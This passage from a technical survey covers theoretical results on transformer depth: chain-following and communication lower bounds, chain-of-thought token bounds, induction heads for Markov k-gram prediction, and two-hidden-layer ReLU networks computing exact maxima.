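Sanford and colleagues state the depth as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 for every k. This is right for powers of two, but their recursion seems to need one more layer for other values. For k = 3 the formula gives three layers, after which each position has followed only two links. The count ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 avoids the problem.

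### The argument that log k layers are necessary

The matching lower bound comes from a model of computer clusters called massively parallel computation. Many machines share the input, and each has far less memory than the whole input needs. In each round, a machine can compute any function of the data in its memory, then send and receive at most as much data as its memory holds. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a cluster can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, provided that the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than the input. The simulation uses one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens to compute their score, and further machines to pass the vectors around and add up the results.

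The argument then uses the conjecture that any such cluster needs on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so a machine that sees only a small part of the graph cannot tell them apart. Doubling solves the problem in about log N rounds, so if the conjecture is true, no method does much better.

The proof turns this question into a chain of links. For an edge between u and v, it writes the nine symbols

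⋆ u † v u † v ⋆ _

From a later u, the first link leads to the second † and the next to the first v. From a later v, two links lead to u in the same way, so two links cross one edge. The input lists all k edges and repeats the list k/2 times, so that the next edge always appears earlier. For k = 8 this takes 289 symbols. Eight links cross four edges, which leads back to the start if the graph is two cycles of four nodes and to the opposite side if it is one cycle of eight.

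A transformer that followed k links in far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture. The repeated list has about 4.5k² symbols, so the argument applies only for k up to about the square root of the input length. The number of heads times the vector length must also stay below k^(1−ε) for some ε > 0. Some limit of this kind is necessary because, if a vector were long enough to hold the whole input, the feedforward network could compute the answer by itself. If the conjecture is true, the doubling construction is optimal within these limits, up to a constant factor.

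### What trained models learned

Sanford and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style decoders with 2 to 6 layers on strings of 100 symbols from a four-letter alphabet. Each string came with a value of k from 0 to 16, and each model had to handle every value. Each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain that a model could follow.

| Layers | Longest chain followed with small error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
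| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 |

These values fit ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 exactly. Five layers should have been enough for chains of up to 15 links, according to the published formula.

The attention patterns also resembled the construction. In a six-layer model following 16 links, one head in the first layer attended to the preceding symbol, and heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 links away. The construction would use 4 links instead of 3. These distances come from a single input, but averages over ten inputs also showed longer jumps in deeper layers. A four-layer model on the same task had no such pattern beyond its second layer and got 61% of the symbols wrong.

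The experiment is a weaker test of the lower bound than of the construction. The vectors had 128 numbers, more than the 100 positions in the input, so the models did not meet the theorem's condition on width. Models with twice as many heads and twice the width did about as well as narrower models with one more layer.

### Long chains alone are hard to learn from

Each of these models was trained on short chains as well as long ones, which turns out to matter. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the task in which half of the links are in the input and the other half must be learned. The input gives k permutations of N items, and another k hidden permutations stay the same across all examples. The answer is the result of applying hidden and given permutations in turn to a starting item. For example,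 a model might have to combine "John plays quarterback" from a prompt with the learned fact that quarterbacks play football. For k a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can express the task, again by doubling.

Learning it from full-length examples is much harder. Wang and colleagues consider learners that see only averages over the data, each with some error, which is a common model of gradient descent. They prove that such a learner needs either a number of queries exponential in k or averages so precise that estimating them takes exponentially many examples. Yet about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. A partly correct solution is almost uncorrelated with the final answer, so the averages barely change as the learner makes progress.

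Including shorter chains in training removes the obstacle. If training starts with chains of length 1 and moves on to 2, 4, 8 and so on, one layer learns its part of the doubling construction at each stage. A polynomial number of examples is then enough, about k⁴N⁶ ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a billion for k = 16 and N = 5. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works. An untrained layer attends evenly to everything and passes no useful signal upwards, so the layers above it receive no gradient until it has learned its own step. The model therefore learns the short chains first even without a schedule.

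These guarantees cover a simplified transformer with no feedforward networks, one head per layer, and value matrices already set as in the construction. But the experiments also included an ordinary encoder trained with a standard optimiser. It learned chains of length 4 when trained on 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on chains of length 4.

### A decoder that reads the query last

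The lower bound for following links depends on a conjecture, but Chen and colleagues proved an unconditional one for decoders. Earlier unconditional results covered only a single layer. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that one layer cannot compose two functions on n items if H(d+1)p is less than n log n, where H is the number of heads, d the vector length and p the precision in bits. For 1,000 items, n log n is about 10,000 bits. A single head with vectors of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers exceeds this, so the theorem does not apply to it.

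Chen and colleagues' task has L functions z₁ to z_L, each written out as a table in the input. The computation begins with a value z₀ and looks it up in the first table to get i₁. After that, each lookup needs a key from a query w as well as the previous result:

i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), and so on up to i_L.

The input gives the tables in reverse order, from z_L to z₁, followed by z₀ and then w. Each link still leads backwards, as in Sanford and colleagues' task. But looking up the continuation of a first-table entry in the second table requires w₁, which comes later in the input and is therefore hidden by the mask. The doubling construction therefore fails. The vector at an entry could instead store an answer for every possible key, but the task has too many keys for a short vector to hold all the answers.

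The theorem states that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task if Hdp is at most n^(1/16ᴸ), where n is now the number of input tokens. It holds for any feedforward function and any position vectors, with or without layer normalisation.

For two layers the exponent is only 1/256, so the bound is about 1.06 bits for an input of a million tokens. It would rule out Hdp = 1,000 only once the input had 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem describes how Hdp must grow with input length, and it places no limit on any decoder that people use.

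### The communication argument

The proof treats the decoder as a communication protocol among L + 2 players, one for each table, one for z₀ and one for w. Each layer is one round, in which every player sends what it has to the players whose text comes earlier, and each of them replies with at most 2Hdp bits per token of the sender's text. The replies are this short because attention returns only a few sums for each head. The players who reply then forget what they received, since masked attention carries nothing from later positions to earlier ones.

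When L = 1, the last position needs the table row that z₀ points to, but it does not have z₀ before the only round, so its query cannot select that row. To work for every row, the information it receives would have to contain nearly the whole table.

Chen and colleagues repeat this argument for more layers. They show that after ℓ rounds, a large set of possible contents for tables ℓ to L would still have produced exactly the same messages to all players later in the text. Those players therefore send the same requests whichever of these contents is the real one. The proof can then choose one set of replies for the next round that fits many of these contents, so the set of possible contents stays large.

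After L rounds, the last position has received identical messages for many different versions of table L, so it must give the same answer for all of them. Depending on the query and the other tables, the answer could be in any of a great many rows. For the decoder to always be right, all these versions would need the same entries in all those rows. Too few tables match in this way to account for all the versions, so the decoder is wrong on some input.

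Each table is much longer than all the text after it. Otherwise, a later player could copy an earlier table, because the amount of information a player can receive is proportional to the length of its own text.

### One more layer, an encoder or written steps

The same task becomes easy after any one of three changes to the decoder.

| Model | Layers | Hdp |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | L | Must exceed n^(1/16ᴸ) |
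| Decoder | L + 1 | A power of log n is enough |
| Encoder | At most 2 log₂ L + 1 | A power of log n is enough |
| Decoder that writes L intermediate tokens | 1 | A power of log n is enough |

With one more layer, the last position can fetch z₀ and then do one lookup per layer. An encoder can copy w to every position in its first layer, and doubling then works again. For L = 16, the encoder needs at most 9 layers, while a small decoder needs 17. Chain of thought lets a one-layer model do one lookup per written token, because each new token comes after the query and so has access to w, the previous result and all the tables.

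Chen and colleagues call these separations exponential because a polynomial in n is exponentially larger than a power of log n. Earlier proofs that chain of thought makes transformers more powerful relied on an unproved assumption, for instance that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

The separation between encoders and decoders depends on the order of the input. If w came first, every table entry in a decoder could attend to it, and all links would still lead backwards, so about log L layers would be enough for a decoder too.

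### Why the proof does not extend to encoders

A similar theorem for encoders would settle questions about circuits that have been open for decades. A gate is symmetric if its output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, as with majority and parity gates. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder with 6L layers and Hdp of order (s/n)² can simulate any circuit of symmetric gates with depth L and s wires.

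In the simulation, each head fetches one input of a gate. A gate with few inputs fits at a single position. A gate with many inputs is spread over several positions, each of which computes part of the count, and another head combines the partial counts. A lookup table then turns the count into the gate's output. Six transformer layers are enough to simulate each layer of the circuit.

So if some function required Hdp of at least n^ε in an 18-layer encoder, depth-three symmetric circuits for that function would need at least on the order of n^(1+ε/2) wires. Nobody has even proved that any natural function needs more than a constant times n wires in such circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the standard method of fixing random inputs fails because a parity gate stays just as hard when some of its inputs are fixed.

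The simulation assumes that each position may have its own weights. If positions shared weights, a lower bound for encoders would follow from a classical theorem about running time, but Chen and colleagues consider such a bound uninteresting because it would reflect only how little information the weights can hold. The barrier does not apply to decoders because the simulation needs many positions that see the whole input, and in a decoder only the last position does.

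### How many written steps a task needs

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing about one token for each step, so a task never needs a chain of thought much longer than the running time of its fastest algorithm. It may need far fewer tokens than that. A Turing machine needs about N steps to check that N bits are all 1, but a single attention head can do it without any chain of thought.

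The number of steps a decoder must write to follow a chain of links depends on its depth. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer decoder must write at least k tokens to follow k links, unless Hdp is at least of order N/k⁶ for an input of N symbols. A decoder with about log₂ k layers need not write any.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for more familiar tasks. Its model has a fixed number of layers and heads and uses unique hard attention. The weights may differ for each input length, the vectors may be of any length, and the set of symbols the model can write may grow with the input.

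As in Hahn's proof, fixing some of the input bits leaves every vector at an input position dependent on at most c other bits, for a constant c. The transformer then writes its tokens one by one, and fixing at most c more bits per head and layer determines each token. With H heads, L layers and T written tokens, that is at most cHLT more bits. If T grows more slowly than the input length N, the answer is determined while most of the input is still unfixed. This is impossible for parity, which depends on every bit, so T must grow at least in proportion to N.

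| Task | Least number of written tokens | Best construction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Order N | N, by writing the parity of each prefix |
| Product of two N-bit numbers | Order N, even for the middle bit alone | Order N log N, by a Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | Order N | Order N, by listing the lower half in order |
| Reachability in an acyclic graph with E edges and V vertices | Order E log V | Order E log V, by breadth-first search |

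Only multiplication has a gap between the construction and the impossibility result, and that gap is just a logarithmic factor. Earlier written constructions used the schoolbook method, which takes on the order of N² steps. A regular language either is in AC0 and needs no written steps, or needs a number proportional to N.

Amiri and colleagues chose these tasks because flipping a single input bit often changes the answer. Earlier work had connected this property with very sharp minima of the training loss, which training rarely finds on long inputs. Written steps helped in Amiri and colleagues' experiments. Small transformers failed to generalise when they multiplied binary numbers directly, and they made most of their errors in the middle digits, which depend on the most input bits. When they wrote out the Fourier method, they succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 digits. On parity,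 models trained on up to 500 bits still succeeded if they wrote at least about every third prefix. On the median, skipping every second number already caused some failures.

Blank tokens are a poor substitute for written steps under hard attention. Amiri and colleagues proved that a model which writes only dots before its answer needs more than polynomially many of them to compute parity, although an exponential number is enough. In their training experiments, dots did little to extend the lengths at which models learned parity. London and Kanade's models did learn parity with blank tokens, but they had softmax attention and intermediate targets.

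The linear bounds hold for the worst input of each length, and only for hard attention. The parity bound is false for softmax transformers, which can compute parity without written steps, although such solutions are hard to find by training. Amiri and colleagues therefore leave open whether training can find a realistic transformer that solves one of these tasks with a chain of thought shorter than order N.

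## Predicting the next symbol from the last k symbols

When the chain has only one link, the chain-following task is to find the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Guessing that symbol is also a simple way to predict text, because a word that followed a name once is likely to follow it again. Theorists study a statistical version of the task using Markov processes of order k, where the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the last k symbols, called the context. An alphabet of S symbols has Sᵏ contexts, each with its own probabilities. Researchers usually draw these at random for each training sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence.

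The conditional k-gram model is the standard estimate. It finds every earlier place where the context occurred and returns the frequencies of the symbols that followed. Take the sequence

01101110011011

with k = 3. The context 011 occurred three times before, followed by 0, 1 and 0, so the estimated probability of a 0 is 2/3. With k = 1 the context is just the last 1. The eight earlier 1s were followed by five 1s and three 0s, so the estimate now favours a 1, with probability 5/8.

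### The induction head

Two attention layers with one head each can compute the estimate for k = 1. In the first layer, every position fetches the symbol before it, as in the construction for following links. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all positions whose fetched symbol matches its own symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions. In the example, it attends to positions 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 14, each of which comes after a 1.

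This circuit is called an induction head, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues (2021). Their version copies the symbol that followed the latest occurrence, while the version for Markov processes averages over the symbols that followed all occurrences.

Transformers develop these circuits quite suddenly during training. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction heads appeared as the training loss dropped sharply. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first layer mattered mainly because it supplied information to the second.

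### More heads or more layers

The construction extends to larger k by giving the first layer k heads, one for each of the k preceding symbols. A single head in the second layer scores each position by how many of the k symbols before it agree with the context. In the example with k = 3, positions 4, 7 and 12 score 3, and the next best, positions 8 and 11, score 2. Multiplying the scores by a large number puts almost all the attention on the exact matches.

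Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, showed that about log₂ k layers with one head each are also enough. In the first layer, each position adds its predecessor's vector to its own, and also keeps its own vector so that a later subtraction can separate the two. The next layers do the same with positions 2, 4 and 8 places back, so the number of symbols represented at each position doubles with each layer, as the jumps did in the doubling construction for chains of links. The last layer compares contexts as before.

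Rajaraman and colleagues state the depth as ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉, which seems one layer too few. The formula gives one layer for k = 1, where the circuit needs two, and three layers for k = 6, which one of their own impossibility results rules out. Collecting k + 1 symbols takes ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ layers, and the comparison takes one more.

That impossibility result covers attention-only transformers, which have no feedforward networks or layer normalisation. It also assumes that attention in every layer but the last depends only on positions, and that the last layer gives its highest weight exactly to the positions where all k symbols match. Under these assumptions, the vector at each position is a linear function of the symbols. The score that compares two contexts x and y, written as lists of +1 and −1, contains a term xᵀMy for some matrix M. With one head per layer, the rank of M (the number of independent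 directions it can compare) at most doubles with each layer, so L layers give a rank of at most 2^(L−1). If the rank is k − 2 or less, some context does not get its highest score from an exact match.

Under these assumptions, a transformer with one head per layer needs more than 1 + log₂(k−2) layers, which is within one layer of the corrected construction. A two-layer transformer needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, and the construction uses k. Both constructions are therefore nearly optimal among attention-only transformers that satisfy these assumptions.

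### Training runs that beat the constructions

Standard transformers did better than these results suggested. Ezra Edelman and others had reported earlier in 2024 that models with a single head did no better than predicting from one preceding symbol. Rajaraman and colleagues trained one-head models for longer, on binary sequences, with three runs for each k. Two-layer models came close to the best possible loss for k up to 4, and three-layer models for k up to 8, the largest value tried.

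No known construction explained this. With one head per layer, two layers were known to be enough only for k = 1. The attention-only results rule out two layers for k = 4 and three layers for k = 6 and above. These trained models had feedforward networks and layer normalisation, so the results did not apply to them but did suggest where to look for a better construction.

### Packing k symbols into one vector

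Rajaraman and colleagues found a construction with three layers and one head per layer that works for every k. It replaces the list of the last k symbols with a single weighted sum. For k = 3, the newest symbol gets weight 1, the one before it 3, and the oldest 9. Attention produces these weights if the scores of the three positions are 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3 and all other scores are far lower. (It also divides the sum by 13, which makes no difference here.)

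With a binary alphabet, the packed vector has two entries, the total weight of the 0s and the total weight of the 1s. For the context 011, the 0 is the oldest symbol and contributes 9, and the two 1s contribute 3 + 1, so the vector is (9, 4). All eight contexts have different vectors, for the same reason that different strings of digits stand for different numbers.

Comparing the vectors is harder because attention scores are dot products, and (9, 4) has a larger dot product with three of the wrong contexts than with itself. Rescaling every vector to length 1 solves this, because the dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is largest for an exact match.

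| Context | Packed vector | Dot product with (9, 4) | Cosine with (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | (13, 0) | 117 | 0.914 |
| 001 | (12, 1) | 112 | 0.944 |
| 010 | (10, 3) | 102 | 0.992 |
| 011 | (9, 4) | 97 | 1 |
| 100 | (4, 9) | 72 | 0.742 |
| 101 | (3, 10) | 67 | 0.652 |
| 110 | (1, 12) | 57 | 0.481 |
| 111 | (0, 13) | 52 | 0.406 |

Layer normalisation does the rescaling if the model stores every number together with its negative, as in Chiang and Cholak's network for parity. Because 011 scores only 0.008 higher than 010, the model must multiply the scores by a large number. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an exact match about 3,000 times the weight of 010.

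The context at the last position includes that position's own symbol, but the context for an earlier position i must stop just before i, because i holds the symbol that may need copying. The first layer therefore packs the k symbols ending at each position into a vector, and the second layer packs the k symbols before each position into another. The third layer compares the last position's vector from the first layer with every other position's vector from the second.

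### What the packing costs

The vectors have 6S + 3 entries regardless of k, or 15 for a binary alphabet, not counting the negative copies. The construction keeps this width fixed by using more bits per entry. Rajaraman and colleagues remark, without a full proof, that on the order of log n + k bits per entry are enough to get within about 1/n of the conditional k-gram model on sequences of length n.

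For binary symbols, the two most similar contexts are the one with only 0s and the one with a 1 as its newest symbol and 0s elsewhere. Their cosine is 0.0035 below 1 for k = 3 but only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ below 1 for k = 9. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so at that precision the two contexts' scores are indistinguishable when k = 9. The claim for every k therefore assumes that precision grows with k. This limit applies to the packing, which trained models may not use.

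### One head in each of two layers

The two packing steps do not depend on each other, so Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, first replaced the two packing layers with one layer that has two heads. They then removed the second head by having the feedforward network compute one packed vector from the other.

In the example, the head at position 14 packs the three symbols before it, 1, 0 and 1, into (3, 10). The network needs the vector for the context that ends at position 14 itself, which means dropping the oldest symbol, moving the other two up one place, and adding the new one. It takes three steps:

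1. Subtract 4 from both entries and apply the ReLU, which gives (0, 6). The oldest symbol contributes 9 and the other two at most 3 + 1 = 4, so only the entry of the oldest symbol stays positive. Normalisation turns the result into (0, 1).
2. Multiply the packed vector by 3 and subtract 27 times the oldest symbol: (9, 30) − (0, 27) = (9, 3).
3. Add the position's own symbol, a 1, which gives (9, 4).

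This is the packed vector for 011, and the second attention layer compares it with the other positions as before. The same steps work for every k and every alphabet.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in the first layer | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per preceding symbol | 2 | k | (k+2)S + k + 1 |
| Doubling | ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ + 1 | 1 | At most 2k(S+1) + S |
| Packing in two layers | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 |
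| Packing with two heads | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 |
| Packing once, then shifting | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 |

The layer count includes only attention layers. The last construction has three feedforward layers between its two attention layers, or two if the model also normalises queries and keys. A standard transformer has only one feedforward network between consecutive attention layers, usually with a single hidden layer, so the result does not quite cover the two-layer models that Rajaraman and colleagues trained.

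### One layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved the matching limit for k = 1 without relying on any conjecture. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number can copy the symbol that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current symbol only if hmp is at least proportional to the input length n. With two layers, hmp need only be on the order of log n, which is exponentially smaller.

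The proof uses inputs of the form

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eᵣ fᵣ ?

where every f is 0 or 1, one of the e's is a question mark, and the other e's are 0. The correct output at the end is the f that follows the earlier question mark. With only one layer, the key and value of each f depend on that f and its position, but not on the symbol before it. The f's together therefore contribute the same weighted average and the same total weight to each head, wherever the earlier question mark is. Anyone who knew these numbers could work out the model's answer for every possible place of the question mark, and so recover all the f's. The numbers must therefore carry at least r = (n−1)/2 bits, and they take up on the order of hmp bits.

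The constant is small. The proof allows at least 3p bits for each number, so it cannot rule out a single head with 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers until the input has roughly 100,000 symbols.

The theorem closes the gap only if it covers the same task and the same kind of model as the two-layer construction:

- **Task.** The theorem is about copying and the construction is about averaging. The hard inputs contain only one earlier question mark, so both give the same answer.
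- **Accuracy.** The construction has an error of order 1/n. The proof still works for any error below 1/2, because rounding the output then recovers f.
- **Model.** Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a position and its vector, and so can the computations before and after attention. This includes the position terms, layer normalisation and feedforward layers of the construction.
- **Order.** The theorem is for k = 1. Putting k − 1 zeros before every e and before the final question mark extends the argument to larger k, with a bound of order n/k.
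- **Alphabet.** The proof needs three symbols, so it does not cover the binary sequences of the training experiments.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a similar bound for k = 2, also with an alphabet of three symbols. Their proof assumes an error of at most 1/(3n), a stricter condition than the one Sanford and colleagues need. For any fixed k and any alphabet of at least three symbols, small transformers therefore need two attention layers, and one head in each is enough.

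The limit comes from attention. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a result that one layer of Mamba, an architecture that updates a stored state at every symbol, can estimate the probabilities of a Markov process.

### What trained models compute

Ekbote and colleagues also trained a two-layer, one-head transformer on binary sequences of order 3. The first layer attended only to the three preceding positions, with more weight on older symbols, as in the packing. The second layer attended mostly to exact matches. They proved that gradient descent finds an induction head for k = 1, but only in a simplified model whose feedforward network already works and whose two remaining groups of weights are trained one after the other. Whether gradient descent also finds one for larger k is an open question.

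The conditional k-gram model is also not the best estimate. A binary process of order 8 has 256 contexts, so a sequence of 1,000 symbols contains each of them about four times on average. The model gives probability zero to any symbol that has not yet followed the current context. If every value of the probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds 1 to every count. In the example with k = 3, this changes the probability of a 0 from 2/3 to (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5.

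*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) showed that the circuit with k heads can make such corrections itself. If the sequence begins with a special start symbol, the second layer can give that symbol a fixed amount of attention, which adds the same amount to every count. The circuit can also use partial matches if the multiplier on the attention scores is moderate. If each agreeing symbol triples a position's weight, exact matches in the example get weight 27, and positions with two, one and no agreeing symbols get 9, 3 and 1. The estimated probability of a 0 is then 66/115, or about 0.57.

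This second correction helps when contexts with the same recent symbols tend to have similar probabilities, because evidence from more common contexts can then improve the estimates for a rare one. Transformers trained without a start symbol relied on partial matches. Those trained with a start symbol learned to add to the counts, and they combined both methods when contexts were related. In the settings where smoothing helps, the transformers matched or beat the classical estimates based on counts.

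## The depth ReLU networks need to compute a maximum

The last construction for Markov processes needed several feedforward layers in a row. Theorists have studied what ReLU networks can compute with few hidden layers mostly through one function, the maximum of n numbers.

ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without jumps. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that any such function of n variables can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear expressions. A network can compute these maxima in parallel and then combine them, so a depth that is enough for the maximum of n + 1 numbers is enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of n variables.

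### The tournament and the conjecture

One hidden layer can compare two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

A ReLU network can compute max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which takes three neurons. For n numbers, the network compares them in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Twelve numbers take four hidden layers and 35 neurons, including two that carry an unpaired number through the third layer.

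Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu showed in 2017 that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot exactly compute the maximum of three numbers. Each hidden neuron's output bends along a whole hyperplane, and its slope changes by the same amount everywhere on it. A sum of such neurons therefore cannot bend on one half of a hyperplane and stay straight on the other. The function max(a, b, c) does this on the hyperplane a = b, where it bends only if c is smaller than both.

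Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, asked whether more layers always make more functions exactly representable, even when networks may be arbitrarily wide. They conjectured that the tournament is optimal for the maximum. The first open case was five numbers, for which the tournament needs three hidden layers. Several proofs then supported the conjecture for restricted networks:

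- **Integer weights.** Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it in full.
- **Decimal fractions.** Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers are necessary.
- **Input-convex networks**, which cannot subtract one neuron's output from another's after the first layer. Valerdi's results imply the conjecture for them.
- **Networks that bend only where two inputs are equal.** Grillo, Hertrich and Loho proved that the depth must grow at least like log log n, and that five numbers need three hidden layers.

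### Five numbers in two layers

The conjecture is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, gave a formula for the maximum of five numbers a, b, c, d and e that needs only two hidden layers. It has nine terms:

- P_a = max(2e, a+b, max(a,c) + max(a,d))
- P_b = max(2e, a+b, max(b,c) + max(b,d))
- P_c = max(2e, c+d, max(c,a) + max(c,b))
- P_d = max(2e, c+d, max(d,a) + max(d,b))
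- Q = max(2e, a+b, c+d)
- R_ac = max(2e, a+c, a+b, c+d), and R_ad, R_bc and R_bd with a+d, b+c and b+d in place of a+c

The maximum is

½ (P_a + P_b + P_c + P_d + Q − R_ac − R_ad − R_bc − R_bd).

For each term, the first hidden layer computes maxima of two expressions, such as max(a,c) or max(2e, a+b), and the second layer compares two sums of these. With a = 7, b = 3, c = 5, d = 2 and e = 4, the four P terms are 14, 10, 12 and 10, Q is 10, and the R terms are 12, 10, 10 and 10. The result is (56 − 42)/2 = 7. If a is the largest number, then P_a = 2a and the other eight terms cancel in pairs, such as P_b with R_bc. The cases of b, c and d are symmetric. If e is the largest, all nine terms equal 2e, and adding five and subtracting four leaves 2e.

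The formula does everything that the partial results had excluded: it multiplies by ½, subtracts, and bends where 2e = a + b. The proofs for restricted networks were correct, but they depended on the restrictions more than the conjecture implied.

### Cutting up a simplex

Bakaev and colleagues found the formula geometrically. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to a polytope whose corners are the functions' coefficient vectors. The maximum of two numbers corresponds to a line segment, of three to a triangle, of four to a tetrahedron, and of n to a simplex with n corners. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to the smallest convex shape containing both polytopes. One hidden layer can therefore make sums of segments, such as parallelograms. A second layer can join two such shapes, for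 example a point and a parallelogram to make a pyramid.

Because a network can subtract, it can compute a polytope's function by adding the functions of its pieces and correcting for their overlaps by inclusion and exclusion. It is therefore enough to cut the simplex into pieces whose functions two hidden layers can compute, provided that two layers can also compute the functions of the overlaps.

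Two perpendicular planes through the centre of a regular tetrahedron can cut it into four identical pyramids with rhombic bases. The simplex for five numbers has one more corner than the tetrahedron, and joining that corner to each pyramid gives four four-dimensional pieces. Each piece is also the join of a rhombus and the segment from the new corner to the pyramid's tip. The first hidden layer makes the segment and the rhombus, and the second joins them. The four pieces are the P terms, and Q and the R terms come from the faces they share.

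Repeating the same step replaces three numbers at a time with one sum of two pairwise maxima. Each extra layer handles about three times as many numbers (5, 11, 29, 83 and so on, starting from two hidden layers), so ⌈log₃(n−2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough. Bakaev and colleagues say the network's size grows linearly with n. But each replacement turns one term into nine, and there are about n/3 replacements, so the construction as written seems to grow exponentially.

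### Two hidden layers for any n

Within about a year, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) improved the results further in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. They searched by computer among functions that take the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they could average each candidate over all orderings and check it only on sorted inputs, where the maximum is the last number. This left a finite system of linear equations, which they solved exactly for up to 12 numbers. Each extra layer multiplies the number of inputs the network can handle by six. They conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough.

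*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers can exactly compute the maximum of any number of inputs. Together with Wang and Sun's theorem, this implies that two hidden layers can exactly represent every continuous piecewise linear function of any number of variables.

| Hidden layers | n = 5 | n = 27 | n = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 3 | 5 | 7 |
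| Bakaev and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rueß and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Brunck and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Necessary with integer weights | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Necessary with decimal fractions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Necessary with any weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One of their two proofs extends the cutting argument. For three numbers, it enlarges the triangle threefold and cuts it along the three lines through its centre parallel to its sides. This gives three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms, and the parallelograms need only one hidden layer. For n numbers, the enlarged simplex splits into n copies of the original and other regions that are sums of smaller simplices. The smaller simplices correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so the proof handles them by induction.

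The last step expresses the weighted sum of all these regions in terms of pyramids. Brunck and colleagues take a family of pyramids over parallelepipeds, all with their tips at the centre, and give each a plus or minus sign. At almost every point, the signs add up to a number that depends only on the region containing that point. Each copy of the simplex gets weight (n−1)!, up to a common sign, so the signed pyramids equal n! times the original simplex plus lower-dimensional terms. Dividing by n! gives the maximum. The group outlined this proof, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases, found the patterns and proposed the concrete constructions. The model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

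The theorem means that the feedforward networks of two consecutive transformer layers can in principle compute the exact maximum of any number of values stored at one position, whereas a single feedforward network cannot do this even for three values.

### Weights with large denominators

The lower bound for decimal fractions is a special case of a theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert. If a prime p divides none of the denominators of the weights, the network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers. In a network with two hidden layers, every prime p with p² < n must therefore divide at least one of the denominators. For n = 81, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7.

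Computers store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2. As a result, no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights can compute the maximum of 10 or more numbers exactly, even if it does all its arithmetic without rounding. For floating-point weights, the number of hidden layers needed is known to within one, because the construction by Bakaev and colleagues uses only binary fractions. The obstacle is a single division by a constant, however. If a network with rational weights computes the maximum, multiplying all its weights by a common denominator gives a network with integer weights that computes a fixed multiple of the maximum, such as 2·max for five numbers.

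### The price in width

*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplified the construction with the help of AI proof search in Lean and gave explicit widths. The first hidden layer has n(n−1)/2 + n + 1 neurons, and the second has 2^(O(n log n)). For 12 numbers, the formulas give 79 neurons in the first layer and about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ in the second, compared with 35 in the whole tournament.

The first of these widths is nearly optimal, since Shunqi Lu proved that the first layer needs at least n(n−1)/2 − 4n/3 neurons. For the second layer, no known lower bound grows with n, so the gap between the known construction and the proven lower bound is again large.

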